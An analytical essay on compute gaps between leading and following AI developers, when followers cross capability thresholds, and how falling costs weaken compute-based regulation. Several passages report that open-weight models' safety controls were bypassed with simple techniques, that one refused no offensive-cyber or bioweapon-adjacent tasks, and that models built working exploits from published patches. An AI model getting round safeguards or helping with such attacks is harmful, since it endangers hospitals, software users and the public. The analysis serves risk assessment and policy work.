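In 2024, the four American companies spent about $250 billion. By October 2026, they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. The spending is straining even these companies. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, fell 70% in a year, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.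 Pilz and colleagues also expected that leaders could raise their investment exponentially only for a limited time.

At a constant exchange rate, the four American companies spent about 17 times as much as the two Chinese ones in the third quarter of 2025 and 11 times as much a year later. The ratio fell despite record American spending.

Much of that change comes from Tencent's unusually low spending in the third quarter of 2025. According to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), Tencent spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about 179% more than in the same months of 2025. If we use Tencent's average quarterly spending in each year instead of its third-quarter spending, the ratio falls only from about 15 to 13. The comparison also leaves out ByteDance, another large Chinese buyer, and includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

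### Whether the compute ratio is widening

Spending is an imperfect measure of compute. *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (东方财富网, 2026) attributes the increase in Alibaba's capital spending partly to more expensive chip components, and partly to purchases of general-purpose processors for AI agents and the timing of orders. Chinese companies also get less computing power from each chip. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power.

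By the same account, the United States acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. The increase suggests that its lead over China is widening, but the US share could have grown because the shares of other countries fell. The estimates rely on customs records, so they may omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has about five times China's compute and expects the gap to stay the same size, since Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the US-to-China ratio at roughly seven in November 2026. The two sources may count different chips, so the difference between their estimates isn't evidence of a trend.

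The compute ratio between individual developers can also differ from the ratio between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, so OpenAI probably has 5 to 10 times as much as DeepSeek, or a little more. If China concentrated its chips in one project, that project could catch up with an American developer even while the national ratio grew. The trend has been clearer for smaller followers. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing a growing gap between how much compute companies can afford and how much universities can.

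The ratio between the large American and Chinese companies will probably widen in 2027, because new export controls limit what the Chinese companies can buy. In November 2026, the US government began requiring licences to sell advanced chips to data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It also began requiring them for large data centres to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Ganglani reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company's next model would take longer to train. Alibaba may lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and overall investment, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), though it still expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and early 2028.

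If the four American companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and the two Chinese ones keep spending at their third-quarter rate, the spending ratio will rise from 11 to about 13. The compute ratio could rise further if the Chinese companies have to replace Nvidia's chips with weaker domestic ones.

### How much of the change efficiency explains

Tencent's spending rose more than sixfold while Alibaba's rose by 60%. Shared efficiency gains can't easily explain this difference, because both companies can read the same papers and download the same open-weight models. The timing of orders and access to chips explain it better, as they do recent changes in the ratio between the American and Chinese companies' spending.

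Efficiency may matter more for total spending, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. If efficiency tripled over the year and nothing else changed, the formula would produce the 84% rise in American spending with a γ of about 0.36. But customer demand and competition also changed, and either could account for much of the rise. Estimating γ from spending totals would attribute the whole rise to efficiency.

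Companies' explanations show that the same kind of progress can lead to different plans. Meta treats efficiency as a reason to expect that a large investment will pay off. It expects to make its Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and told investors that this would make the agent profitable once its revenue had grown. In the same quarterly update, it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.

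Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline as it needs less new equipment, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Lau said the company's finances would improve from 2028 because the data centres would already be built and equipment should be cheaper. Computing efficiency was also multiplying every year, he said, so the same facilities would do more training and generate more text. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, added that the company could already serve customers with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

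If other leaders respond as Meta did and other followers respond as Tencent did, efficiency gains will widen the compute ratio even when both sides have the same methods. Two companies are too few to establish that pattern, and Tencent has a reason to play down its need for chips it may not be able to buy. Alibaba blamed export rules, not efficiency, for the possible cut to its plans. Forecasts of the ratio for the next year or two should therefore depend more on who can obtain chips than on how fast algorithms improve.

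## Working out when followers reach a fixed capability threshold

The Leader's compute advantage over the Follower can grow for years while the Follower keeps gaining abilities that only the Leader used to have. A customer who wants the best model cares mainly about the Leader's advantage, but a hospital worried about AI-assisted hacking cares more about the Follower's new abilities, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to get into its systems, even if a better one exists.

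### Capability X

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of developer: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a secondary developer with a moderate budget, and an individual or small group with very little compute. A model gains some ability, Capability X, once its performance passes a certain level. At first no one can afford to reach that level. Then one efficiency gain takes the large investor past it, and later gains do the same for the secondary developer and eventually the individual, without any of them spending more on compute.

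The large investor has a temporary monopoly on Capability X, but it keeps advancing during that time. In Heim and Pilz's account, it has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary developer reaches X.

Pilz and colleagues note that most real thresholds are rapid but continuous improvements, not sharp cutoffs. A model that succeeds at a task once in twenty attempts may be good enough for someone who can easily retry, but useless to someone who needs it to work the first time. Any estimate of when a developer will reach a capability should therefore include the assumed success rate.

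### Calculating the date

Suppose that a capability takes K operations to train today and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. A developer with C operations reaches it after

t = ln(K / C) / ln g

This is the formula for the lag, with K in place of the Leader's compute. For a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today, it gives these waiting times:

| Developer's compute | Threefold annual fall | Tenfold annual fall |
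|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (the Follower) | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years |

If someone has already reached the capability, g is the rate of catch-up progress. K is often as uncertain as g. If the first model to show the capability used three times as much compute as it needed, every date in the table moves a year earlier at the slower rate and about six months earlier at the faster one.

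A developer with a fixed budget in dollars reaches the threshold sooner, because chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together with threefold algorithmic progress, this cuts the longest wait from 6.3 years to 4.8.

Past declines in cost have been about this fast. ImageNet training costs fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, or at least 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a thousandth of the necessary budget would have to wait about five years. Language models provide a rougher example. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

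The table assumes that developers train their own models. If the Follower publishes its weights as soon as it reaches the capability, the developer with 10^24 FLOP gets the capability after 2.1 years instead of 6.3, and so does anyone else who can afford to run the model. Estimates of when small groups will get a capability are therefore better based on the compute of the strongest developer willing to publish its weights than on the groups' own compute.

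### When access matters more than the ratio

For some capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible at the threshold. An attacker who can already shut down a hospital's network gains little against that hospital from a model ten times as good. Deterrence can work the same way, since a state that can credibly threaten to disable a rival's power grid does not need to be able to do it ten times over.

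The number of developers past the threshold then matters more than the distance between them. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance per year of misusing the capability or letting someone else misuse it. However far ahead the Leader is, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 3% with three such developers and 63% with a hundred.

Some capability thresholds in biology may already be low. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. They warn that similar design tools could be crucial to developing bioweapons. A developer with 10^24 FLOP could train ten thousand models of that size, so the remaining obstacles for such tools are data, expertise and laboratory work. General-purpose models are spreading too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.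 On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to be only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation.

Other harms keep growing with the attacker's resources. A fraudster with ten times the compute of another can approach ten times as many victims, so the ratio of their compute still matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* distinguishes the cases by whether the quantity being measured has an upper limit. If it does, developers with small budgets eventually come close to the leaders, but the leaders keep an advantage if it has no limit and keeps growing fast enough with compute. The same skill can belong to either case. Once an attacker can take one hospital offline, more compute doesn't improve that result, but it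 can increase the number of hospitals hit at once, which has a much higher limit.

### A capability that spread in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic limited access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Just Security, 11 founding partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical software.

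On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Even with that delay, a capability that Anthropic had restricted to about fifty organisations became available for download in under five months. Fasano and colleagues got past the safety controls in 64–100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques.

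Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outside tests also show that GLM-5.3 is capable. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview came out. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have crossed the threshold for building complete attacks without catching up with Mythos overall.

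It is less clear how much harm followed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", came after that. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but less confidently, and expects an expensive period of turbulence. Lambert notes that an attacker who finds a flaw still has to get a victim to encounter it. The disclosures don't show how much harm attackers did, because defenders using AI would also produce a wave of them. A few months without a catastrophe are some evidence that crossing this threshold sped up existing harms rather than causing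 a sudden jump.

### What the leader can do in the interval

The time between when the leader reaches the threshold and when a follower does is useful if somebody uses it to prepare. In the Mythos case, Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became widely available.

Preparation can also move the threshold. If defenders fix the easy flaws, an attacker needs a better model to find the remaining ones. Suppose that better defences multiply the effective compute needed for a successful attack by d each year. The waiting time becomes

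t = ln(K / C) / ln(g / d)

With threefold efficiency progress and d equal to 2, the Follower reaches the capability after 5.7 years instead of 2.1. If defences improve at least as fast as efficiency, the Follower never reaches it. In a field where defence is nearly impossible, d stays close to 1 and the interval only postpones the harm. For biology, Pilz and colleagues suggest physical measures instead, such as controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

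Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of compute. Once attackers have such a model, publishing a fix before delivering it can help them. Defenders should therefore aim to have their fixes installed, not just written, before the follower crosses the threshold.

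The Leader can also run more copies of its model than an attacker can. Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 hidden flaws, and each search by a model has a 2% chance of finding any particular flaw. If the Leader makes 100 searches and an attacker makes 10, the Leader misses 13% of the flaws on average and the attacker finds 18%. The attacker then finds about 24 flaws that the Leader missed, and a single one may be enough for a break-in. If the interval gives the Leader time for 500 searches, the chance that even one such flaw exists falls below 1%. More copies and more time can together let the Leader find nearly every flaw that an attacker would. The example favors the Leader, though, because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that repeated searches don't share blind spots.

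Open-weight models may also be cheap for attackers to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than the other models, but its user could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. The simulations had no active defenders, so these costs are weak evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed against a well-protected network.

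A leader may also have crossed a later threshold by then, as in the Capability Y example. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 had about the same cyber capabilities in June as Opus 4.6 had in February. By June, Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, so defenders with access to it could look for flaws that GLM-5.2 would miss.

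Most defenders did not have access. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 let attackers run long hacking tasks in private, while rules on the most advanced models kept many network defenders from using them. If Saxe is right about where the important threshold lies, followers had already crossed it in June, two months before GLM-5.3. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also warns that attackers have stronger incentives than defenders to automate their work and face fewer barriers. A gap of a few months probably helps large software companies a good deal, since they can use restricted models and update their products quickly. It does much less for organisations that run old software and rarely update it.

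### Automated AI research

A model that can do most AI research without people is harder to classify, because both the threshold and the ratio matter. Suppose the Leader has just reached this threshold and its efficiency now improves tenfold a year, while the Follower's still improves threefold. When the Follower reaches the same threshold 2.1 years later, the ratio of their effective compute has risen from 10 to about 125. If the Follower's progress then also speeds up to tenfold a year, the ratio stays at about 125. This example leaves out copying, which would reduce the gap, and any further acceleration from research feedback loops, which would increase it. Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to benefit from running more automated researchers.

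Someone trying to stop anyone from building dangerous AI would still worry about the threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model that can do AI research could therefore find better algorithms without another large training run. Even a follower 125 times behind could use such a model to work towards more dangerous systems. To stop this, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones.

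Barnett adds that developers have strong incentives to build such models, partly because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can itself cause mass harm. A government also could not easily reverse the step, because training a large model normally leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and there is no known way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

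Calculated crossing dates are least reliable here because nobody knows K. If full automation would take between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, the Follower would reach it in 2.1 to 6.3 years at threefold progress. Automation will also probably arrive in stages. Models already choose some experiments more efficiently than human experts but struggle with open-ended projects, so there may be no single date when a developer crosses the threshold.

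### What falling costs do to compute rules

Compute is attractive to regulate because large training runs need many chips in one place, which makes them relatively easy to detect. In the scheme Barnett analyses, states would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute and keep all large clusters in monitored data centres. This works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the limit are safe, and falling costs undermine both conditions.

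Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and a treaty prohibits runs above 10^26. The tenfold safety margin disappears after 2.1 years at threefold annual progress and after one year at tenfold. At 60-fold, the highest estimate Barnett cites, it lasts less than seven months. To preserve the margin, governments would have to keep lowering the limit:

| Years from now | Limit at threefold progress | Limit at tenfold progress |
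|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month. At tenfold progress, inspectors would therefore have to account for individual chips within five years. At threefold progress, the limit after five years would still correspond to about 33 H100s running for a year, a small cluster but a noticeable purchase. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer chip is enough, but does not estimate when.

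Because some gains depend on scale, these projections may overstate how quickly a few chips become dangerous.

Developers can also cross a threshold without a new pretraining run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would have treated the two models as identical. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Pretraining Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If GLM-5.3's base model took a similar amount, GLM-5.3 could have stayed below the EU's threshold unless post-training used a very large amount of compute.

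Besides lowering the limit, governments could restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. Barnett thinks this would probably be necessary for a restraint lasting more than a few months. Governments might enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. Interviews would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves, which is another reason Barnett wants governments to act before such systems exist. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. Barnett gives no calculation to support the claim that acting early would cost relatively little. The argument about timing is stronger, because governments can relax a restriction later but cannot recall a published method or model.

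Compute rules remain better suited to watching for new capabilities than to containing old ones. As long as the developers with the most compute reach each new danger first, a government that requires reports on the largest training runs will know where to look, even if it never lowers the reporting threshold. Pilz and colleagues support oversight of large developers for this reason, but only "for a time". Once followers can reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold, the government has to rely on whatever defences it prepared in the meantime.

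## Checking for performance ceilings and diminishing returns

The Follower can still be far behind when it crosses a fixed threshold, because the Leader keeps improving beyond that point. But if performance has a ceiling, the Leader eventually can't improve any further, and the Follower can catch up even if the Leader adds chips much faster.

### How a ceiling closes the gap

Suppose two developers start with a score of 0 on a test with a maximum of 100. The slower one halves its distance from the maximum every year. The faster one buys more chips and cuts its distance to a quarter of the previous year's.

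| Years | Faster developer | Slower developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 75 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 98.4 | 87.5 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 3.0 |

The gap can't exceed the slower developer's distance from the ceiling of 100, and that distance keeps shrinking whatever the faster developer does. Extra chips widen the gap for a while, but it still closes as the slower developer approaches 100.

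Near a performance ceiling, better algorithms barely improve the Leader's models, which Pilz and colleagues describe as a weakening of the performance effect. Those algorithms still reduce the compute needed to reach any level below the ceiling.

### Technical ceilings, practical ceilings and diminishing returns

A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has extracted everything useful from its data. The irreducible loss in a scaling law is one example. Pilz and colleagues cite Hestness and others (2017), who expected accuracy to stop improving once a fixed design had learned all it could from a fixed training set. Hestness's team saw this only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were far from such a limit. A developer can also move this kind of ceiling by collecting new data or changing the design.

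Performance reaches a practical ceiling when further improvements no longer matter to the user, so the same accuracy can be at the ceiling for one user and well below it for another. A voice-controlled appliance that accepts a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and most users would not notice a better one. But a bank that reads 100 million handwritten amounts a year would still want to cut errors from 1% to 0.1%, which would prevent 900,000 mistakes a year.

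Diminishing returns alone do not make followers catch up. Suppose a measure rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute. Returns diminish steeply, because each point requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Yet a developer with ten times its rival's compute stays one point ahead for as long as it keeps that ratio.

Scores on any test with a maximum should flatten as they approach it, so a plateau doesn't show that compute has become less useful on harder problems. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%, with each further tenfold increase in compute adding only one or two points. But a gain of 1.5 points from 90% closes 30% of the gap to 95%, and a tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of reducible loss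 under the scaling law used here.

Even a real performance ceiling may not end a leader's market dominance. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company can build its models into products people already use, as Google did when it added its chatbot to its search engine and office software. Customers may then stay even if a rival's model is just as good.

### The rise and fall of the loss gap

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues apply this reasoning to pretraining loss. Two developers start with the same $1,000 training budget, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps that budget forever and the other spends more every year. Three growth factors determine what happens next:

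- Hardware improves by a factor of g_h = 1.4 a year for both developers.
- Algorithms improve by a factor of g_a = 2.8 a year for both, a figure from Ho and colleagues' study of language models.
- The richer developer also multiplies its spending by g_i = 3.57 a year. This comes from a historical fivefold annual growth in training compute, divided by the 1.4 that hardware contributed.

The poorer developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the richer one's grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their losses is

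A·((g_a·g_h)^t·C_0)^(-α) − A·((g_a·g_h·g_i)^t·C_0)^(-α)

Here C_0 is the starting compute, and A and α are the constants of the scaling law. The irreducible loss cancels because both developers have the same floor. With the paper's values, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Ratio of physical compute | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.20 |
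| 5 | about 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | about 200 million | 0.03 |

To find the peak, Gundlach and colleagues set the derivative of the difference to zero:

t = ln(ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_a·g_h)) / (α·ln g_i)

The two inner logarithms are 2.64 and 1.37, so their ratio is 1.93, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.66. Dividing this by 0.155 × 1.27 gives 3.3, so the disadvantage of a fixed budget peaks 3.3 years after that budget was state of the art. OpenAI spent perhaps $25,000–50,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so on these assumptions the disadvantage of having only GPT-2's budget peaked around 2022.

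The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the older estimate of 0.057, the whole curve stretches by a factor of 2.7, so the peak and convergence both take 2.7 times as long. The peak then comes after 9.1 years, which the paper rounds to about 10.

Faster algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. If g_a were 10 instead of 2.8, the difference in loss would peak after only two years, at 0.12 instead of 0.20. Shared efficiency gains shrink the compute leader's advantage when it is measured by loss.

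The same pattern appears if the invented Leader now triples its chips every year and the Follower adds none, while algorithms still improve threefold for both. The difference in loss rises from 0.030 to 0.036 over about two years, then falls back to 0.030 by the end of year five, even though the Leader by then has 2,430 times as many chips as the Follower.

The richer developer could not keep increasing its spending indefinitely. By year 20, a single training run would cost over $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. But this limit doesn't preserve its lead. When Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth in spending after five years, the loss gap hardly changed, because the richer developer was already gaining so little from extra compute.

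People who only want to run a model may catch up sooner than those who train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times as large every year. A well-trained model that is ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train, because it also needs ten times as much training text. The affordable model therefore improves very quickly until the user can run the largest one available. Users still depend on a large developer to make its model available, so they do not become independent competitors.

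The paper's data support the claim about running models better than the claim about training them. Among commercial models, those priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens moved very close to the best. The evidence on training was inconclusive. Few developers disclosed their training compute, so the researchers used parameter counts as a rough substitute, which developers publish only for open models. The gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing. The formula predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak in about 2027, so a growing gap in 2025 is equally consistent with the formula and with a gap that never closes.

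### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson wrote with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown in July 2026, extends the argument to other measures. It assumes that more compute never makes the best available model worse, and that one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. A measure is "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it does not.

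Every measure with an upper limit is meek, for the same reason that the gap on the 100-point test closes.

Measures without an upper limit are harder to classify. Suppose that the Follower's effective compute triples every year and the Leader's grows ninefold. If both start from one unit, they have 3^t and 9^t after t years, so the logarithm of the Leader's compute is always twice the logarithm of the Follower's. What happens to the gap depends on how the measure grows with compute, C:

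- If the measure gains a point for every tenfold increase in compute, it grows as log C. The Leader is 0.48 points ahead after one year and 4.8 points ahead after ten.
- If it gains a point only when log C doubles, it grows as log log C. Going from 10^13 to 10^26 FLOP adds one point, and the next point takes 10^52. The Leader's logarithm is always double the Follower's, so it always leads by exactly one point.
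- If it grows even more slowly than log log C, doubling the logarithm adds less and less. The gap shrinks to zero.

With realistic starting amounts, the gap in the log log C case approaches one point instead of starting there, but log log C is still the dividing line. The proof also requires that, when the measure is plotted against log log C, its slope eventually only rises or only falls. This excludes measures that keep stalling and then jumping.

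Hardly any useful measure without an upper limit grows as slowly as log log C, so in practice the important question is whether a measure has a limit.

The dividing line is different if the compute ratio stays constant. A tenfold advantage then always adds one point to a measure that grows as log C, so log C itself becomes the boundary:

| How the measure grows | Gap if the ratio stays at 10 | Gap if the Leader's compute grows exponentially faster |
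|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | Shrinks to zero eventually | Shrinks to zero eventually |
| log log C | Shrinks to zero | Approaches a constant |
| log C | Stays constant | Grows |
| A positive power of C | Grows | Grows |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also proves that its classification still holds if both developers' compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, although convergence then takes longer.

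### Two measures of the same capability

A measure with a ceiling is often closely related to one without a ceiling. For example, suppose that answering a test question takes T tokens and every token must be right. If L is the reducible loss, the probability that the model gets each token right is about e^(-L), and the probability that it gets the whole answer right is about e^(-LT). When LT is small, the error rate is therefore about LT. Halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times as much compute.

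If the Follower's model gets 10% of answers wrong, the Leader's gets 7% wrong. If both then gained threefold in efficiency each year for ten years, these rates would fall to 1.8% and 1.3%, narrowing the score gap from 3 points to about half a point. But the Follower would still make 1.43 times as many errors as the Leader. On a scale that counts orders of magnitude of error, where going from 99% to 99.9% reliability is one step, the Leader would remain 0.155 steps ahead. That lead would grow if the Leader also added chips faster than the Follower. These numbers are rough because real answers aren't strings of independent tokens.

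In games, the win rate against a fixed opponent has a ceiling of 100%, but playing strength may not. In the Hex experiments described earlier, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, which multiplies strength by about 18. Suppose the Follower's program is as strong as the best human player and the Leader has ten times the Follower's compute. Each row below adds a tenfold efficiency gain that both share.

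| Shared gain | Follower beats the human | Leader beats the human | Leader beats the Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.98% | 95% |

Anyone who only wants to beat human players will soon have no reason to prefer the Leader's program. Chess has already reached this point, since a cheap phone can defeat the world champion. When the two programs play each other, the result depends on their relative strength, so the Leader keeps its whole advantage. Strength may also have a ceiling in some games, because nobody can improve on perfect play.

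*Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct more often. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible project on its own. The first engineer's measure, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, can't exceed 100%, but the length of the tasks an agent can complete has no obvious limit.

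The paper gives a stylised projection for these two measures, using METR's older trend in which task length doubles every seven months. A large developer and one with a fixed budget start level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. The fixed-budget developer then follows the same path at 55% of the speed, because it benefits from better hardware and algorithms but not from higher spending. The paper's constants give these values:

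| Years after GPT-4 | Success on a four-hour task, large developer | Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget | Task length, large developer | Task length, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 41% | 38 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| 15 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 5 million hours | 1,750 hours |

The projection shows that the same two developers can converge for the first engineer while diverging for the second. It is not a forecast, and its later task lengths are far beyond anything METR has measured.

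The distinction also applies to harm. Total expected harm can rise without limit even if tests show models misbehaving in a falling percentage of cases, because more capable models may do more damage each time. For example, if misbehaviour becomes half as common over four years while the damage per incident doubles every year, expected harm grows eightfold.

The benefit of using more compute to answer questions can also have a ceiling. When a program can check answers, a model can make k attempts and keep one that works. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites a rule in which the logarithm of the success rate is a·k^b, with a and b negative. With invented values of −2 for a and −0.5 for b, the success rate is 14% with one attempt, 53% with ten, 94% with 1,000 and 98% with 10,000. A tenfold advantage in chips therefore adds about 40 percentage points when the starting point is one attempt, but only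 4 when it is 1,000. The Leader could instead use its extra chips to work on ten times as many tasks, and the number of tasks has no such ceiling.

### Converging scores on a leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence of convergence on a scale with no fixed maximum. The paper uses data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%. The gaps to the 20th- and 50th-ranked models shrank by 61% and 66%.

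Adding models to the list could explain part of this result, because it brings 50th place closer to the top even if the original models' scores don't change. Multiple releases by the same company don't explain all of it, because the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold. A model 100 points behind should win about 36% of its comparisons with the leader.

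Voters may also impose a practical ceiling on ratings. Once two models answer an ordinary question well, the better one can't win many more votes by being more accurate. Their ratings could then converge even if the models still differ on problems too hard for most voters to judge.

To derive convergence, the paper's theory requires both diminishing returns and that developers improve most where they are furthest behind, by at least a fixed proportion of the gap. The data fit this second condition reasonably well. In skills such as coding and creative writing, a 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next releases. Raman and colleagues caution that this does not prove competition caused the improvement. Copying, for example, could produce the same pattern.

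### Whether reinforcement learning moves the ceiling

The loss argument assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may break this assumption, because a model can learn skills that people have never written down. Two developers' models could both reach the loss floor for human text and still differ in the skills they learned afterwards.

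Recent evidence supports this concern. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35–75%. If that holds generally, about half of recent progress would have continued even if pretraining loss had stopped falling. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, which train with much more compute.

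The gains seem to be larger for skills that developers train directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures after reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which is based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. On that benchmark, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. One possible explanation, suggested by Epoch AI, is that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. That would fit the idea that reinforcement learning raises performance in some areas long before others.

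Reinforcement learning may let a model exceed what it could learn by imitating people, but it can't raise a ceiling set by the task itself. For example, no training method can make a digit classifier more than 100% accurate. In such cases, better training only brings both developers to the limit sooner.

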